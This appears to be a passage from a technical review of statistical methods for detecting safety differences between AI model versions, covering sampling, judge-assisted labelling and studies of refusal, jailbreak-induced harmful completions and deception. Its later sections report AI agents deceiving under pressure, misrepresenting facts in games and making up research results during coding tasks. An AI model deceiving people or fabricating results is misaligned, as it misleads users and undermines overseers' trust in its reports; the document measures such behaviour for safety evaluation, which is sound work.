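|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.0% | 13.0 points | 1.9 points |
| HERO, first step only | 30.2% | 6.2 points | 7.0 points |
| HERO, both steps | 28.8% | 4.8 points | 6.4 points |

HERO was much less biased than majority vote but more variable. Its control variate, GPT-5's verdict on each object, lowered the standard deviation by about 9%, equivalent to having roughly a fifth more data. However, the historical average of those verdicts came from the older version's objects. If the new version has fewer defects, that average is wrong for the new round, and the adjustment can introduce bias.

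The second dataset is the only safety task in any of these studies. Workers and experts judged whether objects generated from 2,046 prompts violated the company's content policy. Ruan and colleagues learned the workers' error rates from one category of violation and applied them to another, using the words in the prompts as the control variate. HERO again had less bias and a smaller overall error than majority vote. Across the two datasets, the control variate lowered the standard deviation by 5% to 10%, so a sample 10% to 19% smaller would give the same precision. The experiment compared categories of violation, so it does not test whether HERO can detect a safety difference between model versions.

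HERO assumes that each worker has the same error rates in both rounds and that different workers' mistakes are independent given the true label. Gold labels on a random sample make these assumptions unnecessary. In the defect data, the remaining bias of 4.8 points was almost ten times the half-point difference in the worked example, and a larger sample would not remove it. A developer looking for small differences would do better to collect some gold labels for each version and use the historical data to train the judge or choose its weight, because a poor fit there would make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

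## Experiments on stratifying and selecting prompts

Nearly all the methods so far start from a random sample and try to get more information out of it. An evaluator can also choose which prompts to test, or which responses to label, to focus effort where harmful responses are likely. The estimate then needs weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

### Proportional and optimal allocation

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the prompts into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. Let stratum $h$ make up a share $w_h$ of the population, and let $\sigma_h$ be the standard deviation of the labels within it. If the evaluator tests $n_h$ prompts from each stratum, the estimated harm rate is the average of the strata's observed rates, weighted by $w_h$. Its variance is

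$$\sum_h \frac{w_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h}$$

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the population. Optimal allocation, also called Neyman allocation, minimises the variance by taking more prompts from strata where the labels vary more:

$$n_h=n\,\frac{w_h\sigma_h}{\sum_j w_j\sigma_j}$$

Suppose a tenth of prompts have a harm rate of 9.1% and the rest have a harm rate of 0.1%, for an average of 1%. Proportional allocation cuts the variance by about 7% compared with random sampling, roughly what post-stratifying a random sample would achieve. Optimal allocation samples each group in proportion to its population share times its standard deviation. The standard deviations are 0.288 for the risky prompts and 0.032 for the others, so the products are 0.0288 and 0.0284. Almost exactly half the sample therefore comes from the risky tenth, which cuts the variance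 by about two thirds compared with random sampling.

If the new version halves both harm rates, the evaluator needs 4,670 responses per version with random sampling, 4,380 with proportional allocation, and 1,550 with half the sample on risky prompts. If no prompt has a harm probability above 9.1%, even perfect information about randomly drawn prompts could remove only about 8% of the variance. Optimal allocation exceeds this limit by testing five times as many risky prompts as a random sample of the same size.

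Unlike most of the adjustments in the previous sections, this one can also add to the saving from pairing. If every flip is an improvement, pairing alone reduces the number of prompts needed to 1,560, and pairing while drawing half the sample from risky prompts reduces it to about 530.

These figures rely on large-sample formulas, which are unreliable here. Of the old version's 1,550 responses, 775 come from ordinary prompts. On average fewer than one of those is harmful, and there is a 46% chance that none is. When that happens, the standard formula estimates zero variance for this stratum, although it accounts for half the true variance, and the standard error comes out about 30% too small. The rule of three reflects the uncertainty better, since it shows that the rate on ordinary prompts could be as high as 0.39% even after 775 responses with none harmful.

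### Wrong strata and wrong weights

The evaluator has to guess which prompts are risky before testing them. Suppose a classifier still labels a tenth of prompts as risky but misses some of the truly risky ones. The table gives the variance as a multiple of the variance from random sampling.

| Risky prompts correctly labelled | Proportional allocation | Half the sample to the "risky" stratum | Best allocation |
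|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| 10% (chance) | 1.00 | 1.64 | 1.00 |

If the classifier finds only half of the risky prompts, allocating half the sample to its "risky" stratum is slightly worse than not stratifying. The undetected risky prompts are in the other stratum, where the evaluator samples fewer prompts than without stratification and gives each harmful response nine times as much weight as one in the risky stratum. Proportional allocation offers a much smaller reduction in variance but almost never increases it. An evaluator who is unsure of the strata can compromise, for example by allocating a quarter of the sample to the risky stratum.

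Poorly chosen strata make the estimated harm rate less precise but don't bias it, whereas wrong weights do bias it. If the evaluator sampled the two strata equally and applied no weights, the estimate for the old version would be 4.6%, when the true rate is 1%. If risky prompts make up 5% of real traffic but the evaluator assumes 10%, the estimate is 1% when the true rate is 0.55%, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

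The choice of weights can change which version looks safer. Suppose the new version's harm rate is 1 point lower on risky prompts and 0.1 points higher on the rest. Its overall harm rate is 0.12 points lower if risky prompts are 20% of traffic, but 0.045 points higher if they are 5%. The evaluator should therefore take the weights from the population the result is meant to describe, and a large sample of unlabeled prompts is enough to estimate them.

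### Strata based on a judge's scores

When labels cost much more than responses, the evaluator can generate many responses first and stratify them by a judge's score. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines this stratification with PPI. It applies PPI within each stratum, with a separate weight for the judge's scores in each, and then combines the estimates in proportion to the strata's population shares. The paper proves that with proportional allocation and large samples, this method is never less precise than ordinary tuned PPI.

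Stratifying PPI helps most when the judge's errors differ between strata. In a simulation where the judge scored too high in one stratum and too low in the other, ordinary PPI was barely better than human labels alone, while stratified PPI was much more precise. The best allocation concentrates human labels in the strata where the judge predicts them badly. The judge's accuracy in each stratum is unknown beforehand, so Fisch and colleagues estimated it from the judge's stated confidence.

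They tested the method on summaries, answers with cited sources, and photographs of galaxies, dividing each dataset into ten strata by the judge's score. On the summaries, 300 human labels with the judge gave about the same precision as 600 without it. The intervals were up to 20% to 35% narrower than with human labels alone, depending on the dataset, compared with 10% to 25% narrower for ordinary PPI.

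For rare harms, unequal allocation could save more than this. Take the earlier judge that detects 80% of harmful responses and has a specificity of 0.99, at a harm rate of 1%. About 45% of the responses it flags are harmful, compared with 0.2% of the others. The best allocation sends a sixth of the expert labels to flagged responses, which are only 1.8% of the total. For the fall in harm rate from 1.0% to 0.5%, with unlimited judge scores, the gold labels needed per version are:

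| Judge's specificity | PPI with random labelling | Best allocation between flagged and unflagged responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4,270 | 1,890 |
| 0.99 | 3,230 | 1,330 |

The judge with 99% specificity would have to score roughly 16,000 responses from the new version to flag enough of them. The estimate also depends heavily on the two or three harmful responses that experts can expect to find among the old version's unflagged ones. As with ordinary PPI, an inaccurate judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided experts label a random sample of each group.

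Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, separated the contributions of stratification, PPI-style correction and unequal allocation. They used three datasets of human preferences and a set of answers from 19 question-answering systems, for which people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. In the main tests, each method had access to a quarter of the human labels.

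Most of the benefit came from proportional stratification. On the preference data, dividing the items into ten strata by judge score cut the squared error by 7% to 38%. With the best possible weights, using PPI to correct the result with the judge's scores could then remove only another 1% to 5.3%. Without strata, the same correction cut the error by 5% to 38%. Stratification and PPI therefore use largely the same information, and stratification without PPI would probably have produced much of the gain that Fisch and colleagues measured over human labels alone.

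Allocating labels unequally was risky. Liu and colleagues adapted the approach of Fisch and colleagues, using the judge's confidence to decide where to collect more labels. This reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave nearly perfect scores to a group of answers, but people accepted only 77% of them. Because of these scores, the rule reduced the group's labels from 25 to five. A safety judge that is confidently wrong about one kind of harmful response would cause the same problem.

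Liu and colleagues also tried spending a fifth of the labels on a pilot to learn where the labels varied. For the question-answering systems, averaging the learned allocation with the one based on judge confidence gave a lower error than judge confidence alone in 17 of 19 cases. On the preference data, it did so in only 1 of 8. When they pooled the pilot labels with the rest, their 95% confidence intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Pooling biases the estimate because the pilot results influence how many more labels each stratum gets, and therefore how much weight the pilot labels receive.

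More precise estimates for single systems did not always make comparisons more reliable. With 100 labels per system, the wrong system ranked first among the 19 in 14.2% of trials under allocation by judge confidence, compared with 10.1% under proportional allocation. Errors on shared questions partly cancel in a comparison, and unequal allocation can weaken this effect. An evaluator comparing two versions can avoid the problem by using the same strata for both and labelling both versions' responses to every selected prompt.

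### Short tests made of informative prompts

An evaluator can keep only the prompts that best distinguish between models, instead of sampling some strata more heavily. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did this for eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and 192 language models.

Item response theory comes from the design of school and aptitude tests. It describes the probability that a model passes a given prompt as

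$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the prompt's difficulty, and $a$ is its discrimination, or how sharply the probability of passing rises with ability. Passing usually means refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. A prompt provides information $a^2P(1-P)$ about the model's ability, so the most useful prompts have high discrimination and a roughly even chance of a pass. An adaptive test picks the most informative prompt, updates its estimate of the model's ability after the response, and repeats.

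Fonseca Rivera and colleagues selected prompts using three quarters of the models and tested the selection on the rest. On three benchmarks (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard), about ten adaptively selected prompts predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, while using 97% to 99% fewer prompts than the full benchmark. The advantage of careful selection shrank as the number of prompts grew, and with 50 prompts, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

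Reproducing a score is much easier than detecting a small change in it. The study also built three fixed tests of 25 prompts, whose typical errors of about 4 to 7 percentage points were roughly ten times the half-point difference in the worked example. Kaur found that HarmBench itself had only 19% power to detect that difference, and even a perfect short version would do no better.

Versions of the same model are also the hardest to tell apart with a short test. A 40-prompt test could distinguish 99.5% of all model pairs on at least one benchmark. Of the 41 pairs it could not distinguish, 24 were different releases or sizes of models from the same company. Models in these 41 pairs still got different results on a median of 1,052 prompts across the full set.

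New kinds of failure are even harder to detect. The researchers removed prompts on which every model got the same result, since those prompts cannot separate the models. If a new version starts to fail on one of them, the failure will go unnoticed, which is also the danger of removing prompts that never flip. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that scores on safety benchmarks are often close to the maximum, so there may be many such prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the prompts in a short test may not remain informative for future models.

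Item response theory can catch some unexpected changes because it can flag a model that fails easy prompts but passes hard ones. The researchers instructed models to be extremely cautious either on one category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. A check for unusual response patterns flagged 90% of runs in the first case and 97% in the second, with a false alarm rate of 10%. When the instruction applied to every prompt, the check flagged only 35% of runs. Short tests therefore seem best suited to frequent checks during development, followed by a test on a larger random sample of prompts before release.

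### Importance sampling for rare failures

Some failures are so rare that even the riskiest prompts seldom produce them. Importance sampling makes them more common by drawing responses from a different model, usually an altered copy that gives harmful responses more often. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model under test would write response $x$, and $q(x)$ is the probability for the altered copy, each response gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. With $h(x)$ equal to 1 for harmful responses and 0 for others, the estimated harm probability from $k$ responses is

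$$\hat r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the tested model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 times and the altered copy does so once in ten. In the ideal case, every harmful response has a weight of 0.001. Among 500 responses from the copy, about 50 are harmful, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 responses from the tested model instead would have a 5% chance of producing at least one harmful response.

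Real weights vary widely, which reduces the gain. If the copy rarely produces a harmful response that the original is fairly likely to produce, that response has a very large weight when it appears. If the copy can never produce it, the estimate is too low. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced both problems by keeping the altered copy close to the original. They tested five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

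Their results also show that sampling one response per prompt can miss many prompts that sometimes elicit harmful responses. Llama-3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once at temperature 0, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times at temperature 1.

Importance sampling has two limits when comparing versions. It reduces generation noise but not prompt noise, which can be very large for rare harms. When Angell and colleagues reworded the requests without trying to make them more effective, the harm probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. Importance sampling also estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's responses, rather than how often those responses are harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the estimate will be about 1%, even if the true harm rate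 is 1 in 10,000.

In their 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended Qwen 3 4B with a less safe variant in different proportions, measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests, and extrapolated the trend to the original model. Among requests that the original model refused 100 times in a row, they tried to predict which it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses and outperformed importance sampling.

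That test measures how well the method ranks prompts by risk, so it does not show that the estimated rates are accurate. The extrapolation also assumes that the logarithm of the compliance rate changes linearly with the blend. Pernice and Aranguri found this to be roughly true for their model but warn that it may not hold elsewhere. If the relationship curves differently for two versions, the estimated difference between them will be biased, and collecting more responses will not remove the bias.

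At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, but the evaluator normally uses only the token the model picks. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, use the rest of these probabilities to reduce variance. They start with a function that predicts the final outcome from the text so far. At each step, they replace the change in this prediction after the chosen token with its average change over all possible next tokens. This averages out some of the randomness in choosing tokens, and a perfect prediction function would remove all the variance.

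The gain depends on how well a partial response predicts the outcome. The method estimated how often GPT-2 produces particular word sequences. Among the sequences that the researchers could measure well enough, it needed a median of about 1.2% of the computation that ordinary sampling would need for the same precision. The method also estimated the probabilities of different readability scores in stories by TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters. There it reduced the variance of an importance-sampling estimate by a median of 12%, equivalent to adding about 0.9 million stories to the 6.7 million used. Harmfulness usually depends on the whole response, so it probably resembles readability more than a fixed sequence of words.

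### Scoring only what affects the difference

Choosing prompts or responses by their expected value always risks missing something. The November 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues, which skips scoring when two versions give the same response, avoids this risk because the missing scores cancel exactly. With independently generated responses, the method saved almost nothing beyond what a simple cache would save. With coupled generation, the savings fell quickly as training moved the model away from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning and compared later versions with the original:

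| Training steps | Scores avoided | Total cost saved, including generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60–80% | 21–27% |
| 50 | 15–23% | 7–11% |
| 250 | 6–7% | 2–3% |

They also report that coupled generation and selective scoring together cost 46% to 51% less than independent generation with a cache, at similar precision. Nearly all of that saving came from coupling, which needed eight responses per prompt instead of 16. In this comparison, which covered all three later versions at once, selective scoring alone saved only about 2%.

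Selective scoring is therefore most useful for checking small updates during training, especially when an expensive judge or a human expert does the scoring. It may also suit refusals, which are often short and formulaic, so two versions are more likely to produce identical text.

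## Controlled tests of refusal, harmful completions and deception

Researchers have measured variance reduction mostly in tests of accuracy, translation or general preference. Some have measured refusals, harmful completions or deception directly, changing one condition and holding the rest fixed. Few of them were trying to reduce variance, but their records show how often safety labels change by chance, which largely determines how many prompts a paired test needs.

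### Refusal under different serving conditions

Companies that serve language models usually process several users' requests in one batch. Batch size affects rounding in the model's calculations, so it can occasionally change a response even at temperature zero. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching also changes refusals.

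In the first of four studies, Kadadekar used 31,410 scored responses from three small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Kadadekar varied the batch size from 1 to 32 and kept the models, prompts and temperature fixed. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and a test of social bias, with knowledge and reasoning questions as controls. If batching made all responses less stable, the labels on the controls would change just as often as those on the safety prompts.

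An automated scorer's labels changed in 0.51% of safety cases and 0.14% of controls. A human reviewer then read 63 candidate cases and found a real change in behaviour in 17. The other 46 were scoring errors, for example where the model had refused both times in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

False flips like these make a paired test less sensitive even if they are equally common in both directions. Detecting a net change of 0.1 percentage points takes about 40,000 prompts at a flip rate of 0.51%, but about 12,600 at 0.16%. Checking only the flips by hand can remove the false ones and so improve precision with little work. But it can't find real changes that the scorer missed, so the corrected rate may be too low. The rate also depends on a single reviewer's judgment.

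A second study, covering 15 models and 127,224 records, did not replicate the excess of safety flips. Safety labels changed about as often as control labels. The rate of safety flips ranged from 0% to 2.39% between models, and its best predictor was how often batching changed the text of a model's responses at all (a correlation of 0.91 across models). Text changes can be measured without labels. However, the study scored responses automatically, without human correction, and the scorer has more chances to make mistakes when a model's wording changes more often. This could account for part of the correlation.

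In a third study, with 14,250 records, Kadadekar varied which other requests shared a batch of eight. There was no significant overall effect, and the stated smallest detectable difference was 4.7 points. But 28 of the 31 flips went from the safe label to the unsafe one. If flips were independent and equally likely in either direction, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 200,000 tries. They may not be independent, since the count pools three conditions, but the strongest single condition still had a p-value of 0.006. Paired data can therefore show a consistent direction even when the net change is far below 4.7 points. Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, which would tend to hide any effect.

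The last study reran 55 cases whose labels had changed before. The labels changed again in 22 cases with standard serving software, but in none with software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. An evaluator comparing two versions can remove this source of noise by using such software for both, at least on a set-up like the one Kadadekar tested.

### Refusal across seeds and temperatures

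At ordinary temperatures, random sampling changes far more labels than batching does. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

Overall, the models refused 79% to 93% of the time. Between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses. The 20 responses cover four temperatures, so this range overstates the noise in a test that uses only one. For Llama 3.1 8B, labels differed between the five seeds on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

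A paired test depends on how often two single runs disagree on the same prompt. Larsen's stability scores imply a disagreement rate of roughly 2.5% at temperature 0 and 12% at temperature 1. With all 876 prompts and one response from each version, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power would be about 1.5 percentage points at temperature 0 and 3.3 at temperature 1. Collecting five responses per prompt from each version would lower the temperature 1 figure to about 1.5 points. These are best-case figures, because a real version change adds further disagreements.

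Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable, since a single response from Llama matched the majority label only 92.5% of the time across temperatures. This is a serious problem when judging whether a particular prompt is safe, but it matters less when estimating an average rate, because one response per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate and the usual standard error already includes the variation between responses.

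The choice of judge affected the results about as much as the random seed did. Two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels, and switching between them lowered Llama's overall flip rate from 32% to 27.3%.

The unstable prompts were concentrated among the copyright requests. Of these 112 requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. A prompt's topic is therefore a useful auxiliary signal on this set, and a much stronger one than the weapons category in the earlier example. But because of this concentration, a new policy on song lyrics could move the total refusal rate more than a real change in how the model handles dangerous requests, so an evaluator should report the copyright stratum separately. Larsen assigned the categories by keyword after collecting the responses, so the pattern needs checking on new prompts.

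### Choosing which prompt to repeat

If only some prompts give variable responses, an evaluator could save effort by repeating just those. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. Their method starts with a probability distribution for each prompt's refusal rate and updates it after every response. At each step, it selects the prompt whose next response should most reduce the uncertainty in the final result.

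They tried the method on two tasks, with an average budget of 50 responses per prompt, and simulated each strategy 1,000 times from stored responses. On 80 prompts where a judge chose between two models' responses, the method reduced uncertainty faster than cycling through the prompts in order. On 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini, it had no significant advantage.

Part of the reason is that the target was the number of prompts the model refuses more than 95% of the time. The model almost always refused most of the prompts, and it takes many responses to confirm that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%. A prompt with a 90% refusal probability has a 35% chance of being refused ten times in ten tries, but only a 0.5% chance of being refused fifty times in fifty. Nearly all the prompts needed this checking, so there was little to gain from choosing among them.

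Selective repetition would help more with estimating the average refusal rate, which matters for a version difference. Suppose the model always refuses 94 of the 100 prompts and refuses the other six half the time. An evaluator who knew which six varied could estimate the average over these 100 prompts with 6% of the responses. But the evaluator would have to find them first, and could easily miss a prompt that the model fails to refuse once in a hundred tries. Longjohn and colleagues also treat the list of prompts as fixed, so their intervals do not include prompt noise.

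### Harmful completions and the noise of an unchanged model

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise of a harm test by running the same model repeatedly. It studied mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and use a few for each token. Using fewer experts makes a model faster, and the paper examined whether it also makes the model more likely to answer harmful requests.

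The researchers gave 472 harmful requests to each model at temperature zero, once with the usual number of experts and once with about two thirds of them. Each request appeared in a plain form and inside two jailbreak templates. The automated judge Llama Guard 3 labelled the responses, and the researchers compared the labels prompt by prompt with McNemar's test.

Before interpreting any difference, the researchers reran seven unchanged models four times with the prompts in a different order, which gave 84 comparisons where the true difference was zero. Up to 12.5% of the labels changed, but the changes mostly cancelled, and the net difference never exceeded 2.75 points. Four of the 84 comparisons were significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test, close to the 4.2 expected by chance, so the test's false alarm rate was about right.

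Reruns also help when the first run is unusual. Under one jailbreak, all four reruns of DeepSeek-MoE-16B had harm rates 1.5 to 3.6 points below the first run. Using fewer experts raised the harm rate by 1.2 points relative to the average of all five runs, but it would have appeared to lower the rate by about 0.6 points if compared with the first run alone.

The published counts for one model, Qwen1.5-MoE, show how much pairing saves on a safety outcome. The last column gives the variance with separate samples divided by the variance with pairing:

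| Change to the model | Harmful before | Harmful after | Newly harmful | Newly harmless | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun), jailbreak | 46.6% | 46.2% | 9 | 11 | 11.7 |
| Compression to 4 bits, jailbreak | 46.6% | 38.1% | 17 | 57 | 3.2 |
| Fewer experts, jailbreak | 46.6% | 65.0% | 101 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Fewer experts, plain requests | 7.6% | 7.6% | 14 | 14 | 2.4 |

The ratios for the altered models are similar to the median of 2.15 that Kotawala found on accuracy tests, so pairing seems to work about as well here. But the lowest harm rate in the table is 7.6%, and pairing could help less at 1%. Every row also compares a model with an altered copy of itself, whereas a new release may have been retrained much more.

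Even with pairing, a test of this size cannot detect a half-point difference. If a new version caused no more flips than a rerun does under the jailbreak, a test with 472 prompts could detect a difference of about 2.7 points, and detecting half a point would take about 13,300 prompts. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found much larger effects. Under the jailbreak, using fewer experts raised the harm rate by 18.4, 9.5 and 6.6 points on three models, while scores on the knowledge test MMLU fell by less than two points.

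Two human annotators also labelled 587 responses without knowing which condition each came from. For Qwen1.5-MoE, they measured a rise of 13.6 points when counting only clearly harmful responses and 17.0 points when also counting partial answers. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the judge had found a rise of 6.6 points. The annotators found a rise of 2.5 points when counting only clearly harmful responses, which was not significant, and a significant rise of 4.7 points when also counting partial answers. Counting partial answers therefore raised the estimate by more than two points for both models.

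The researchers then proposed a fix, also called SafeStart, which uses all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the response. To test it, they collected 889 new requests and chose their analysis on 28 October 2026, before generating any responses. The fix would count as no worse than the original model if the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the increase in harm was below 3 points. Two of the three models passed, with increases of 0.6 and 0.8 points. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had an increase of 2.6 points, but it failed because the upper end of its interval was not below 3.

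This kind of test requires the evaluator to state in advance how large an increase would be acceptable. It gives a clearer answer than a non-significant result, which may only mean the test was too small. A 3-point margin is still six times the half-point difference in the worked example.

### Harmful completions in replayed conversations

Developers measure much lower rates when they use ordinary conversations. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the last response with a new one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and labelled the result automatically. It compared the rates with those from a similar simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors in the simulation would affect both versions. Only two categories changed significantly. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

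Detecting the first of these changes with 80% power takes about 235,000 responses per version by the standard formula. OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of responses as independent samples. A paired test could need as few as 39,000 per version if both simulations replay the same conversations and the new version fails wherever the old one did. The saving would be much smaller if failures at these rates are mostly due to chance in generation.

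The evidence for the two changes is fairly weak. The company used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing several categories, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed. According to the card, the labels may also be imprecise for rare behaviours. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses would produce more false violations than there are real ones.

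A mistaken scoring rule can also create a large difference on a harder test. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports a score of 86.8% for avoiding hateful content. The company traced the low score to requests to translate offensive text, a task its policy allows.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* supports the replay method mainly for large changes. In 8 of the 11 cases where a category's real rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous version's rate did. This result provides little evidence about the simulation's accuracy for smaller changes.

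### Deception

Deception is harder to label because a false statement may be an honest mistake, so the evaluator has to know what the model knew. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first asks the model a neutral question to check that it knows the relevant fact. Only cases that pass this check count towards the deception rate.

Another approach is to give the model the facts. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 tasks in which the agent receives explicit evidence, such as a message that a file does not exist. Each task has a neutral version and one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. The facts, materials and tools are the same in both. A judge model decides whether the agent misrepresented the situation.

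The added conditions increased deception in all nine models and all three kinds of task. On tasks that required tools, GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate rose from 2.2% under neutral conditions to 36.8% under pressure. On long tasks with several steps, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3.1% to 99.6% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 53.1% to 78.6%, so pressure reversed which of the two was more deceptive.

Such tests make deception common enough to measure with a few hundred tasks. But a developer cannot assume that a difference measured under pressure has the same size, or even the same sign, in ordinary use. The judge also limits precision. Its verdicts matched the combined verdict of five human annotators on 97 of 100 cases, and errors on 3% of cases could easily hide or create a half-point difference.

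*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) measured deception in a game for four AI agents. The agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food and one deducts points, but only one agent knows which room deducts points. A panel of three judge models labelled the informed agent's behaviour, counting silence as deception if it left the others uninformed. Each of eight models played the informed role 49 times against the same mix of opponents. Deception rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for three other models.

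With 49 runs, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Terra is 2% to 17%. Comparing two versions with 49 runs each would detect a difference of about 28 points if their rates were near 50%, or a rise from 6% to about 26%. The test is large enough to distinguish very different models, but not successive versions that behave similarly.

Developers publish much lower rates for ordinary use. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees. These actions include making up research results, but also some that deceive no one, so the rate of deception alone would be lower. OpenAI also describes deception tests on conversations that resemble real traffic in the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos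 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception, although the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

### Few scenarios and many runs

A deception test often consists of a handful of elaborate scenarios that the evaluator runs many times. Repeating a scenario provides no information about other scenarios, so the earlier correction for related prompts applies here too. The evaluator divides the total number of runs by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is now the number of runs per scenario. With a correlation of 0.2, this gives:

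| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 23 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 27 |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 64 |

Eight scenarios with eight runs each provide more information than five scenarios with fifty runs each. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by the correlation, no matter how many times the evaluator repeats each scenario. For eight scenarios, that limit is 40.

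*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* has nearly the same design as the third, with eight domains and up to 64 rounds in each condition. If the rounds were independent, the smallest detectable difference between two conditions would be about 25 percentage points when rates are near 50%. If rounds in the same domain had a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 38 points. Some of the paper's measures use only the rounds in which the model lied, so it sensibly treats small differences in them as descriptive.

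Pairing does not solve this problem if the difference between the versions varies by scenario. In Xu and colleagues' neutral tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro was 4.7 points more deceptive than the smaller V4-Flash when using tools, 2.9 points less deceptive when coding, and 28.8 points less deceptive on long tasks. Running the tool tasks more times would not have revealed the difference on long tasks.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) correctly calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios, with all their questions and rewordings, while keeping paired conditions together. It uses a preregistered analysis and treats two conditions as equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero.

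### Auxiliary signals for deception

None of these deception studies measures how much control variates, stratification, regression adjustment or PPI would reduce the number of labels needed. They also don't use probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, as auxiliary signals. OpenAI does run similar classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra to stop unsafe answers in sensitive domains, and Casey and colleagues reduced one model's deception rate to 0% by shifting its activations in a direction associated with honesty.

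A deception probe could replace the judge in PPI. Like a judge, it would save a much larger share of expert labels when the outcome is common, so it would help most on tests that provoke deception. Retraining can change how a model represents honesty, so a probe trained on the old version might be much less accurate on the new one. The expert labels would still prevent bias, but the probe would save fewer of them.

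Partial responses are another possible signal. *The Point of No Return* (2026) stops a model after each sentence of its reasoning and generates 50 continuations to estimate how likely the response is to end in deception. A model trained on these estimates could serve as the prediction function that Re and colleagues' method needs to average out randomness in generation. Collecting the estimates takes a lot of computation, so this would be worthwhile only if the evaluator could reuse the function for many versions.

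### How the three outcomes compare

| | Refusal | Harmful completions | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in ordinary use | 0.3–0.6% of harmless prompts | 0.02–0.07% in the categories that changed | Probably below 0.25% of coding tasks |
| Rate on targeted tests | 79–93% of harmful prompts | 1–37% on plain requests, up to 92% with jailbreaks | 2–58% on neutral tasks, up to 100% under pressure |
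| Cost of a gold label | Low | Moderate | High |
| Main difficulty in labelling | Rewordings and partial refusals | Partial answers and policy limits | Establishing what the model knew |
| Most promising signals | Old version's response, topic, judge | Old version's response, judge | Judge, and perhaps probes |

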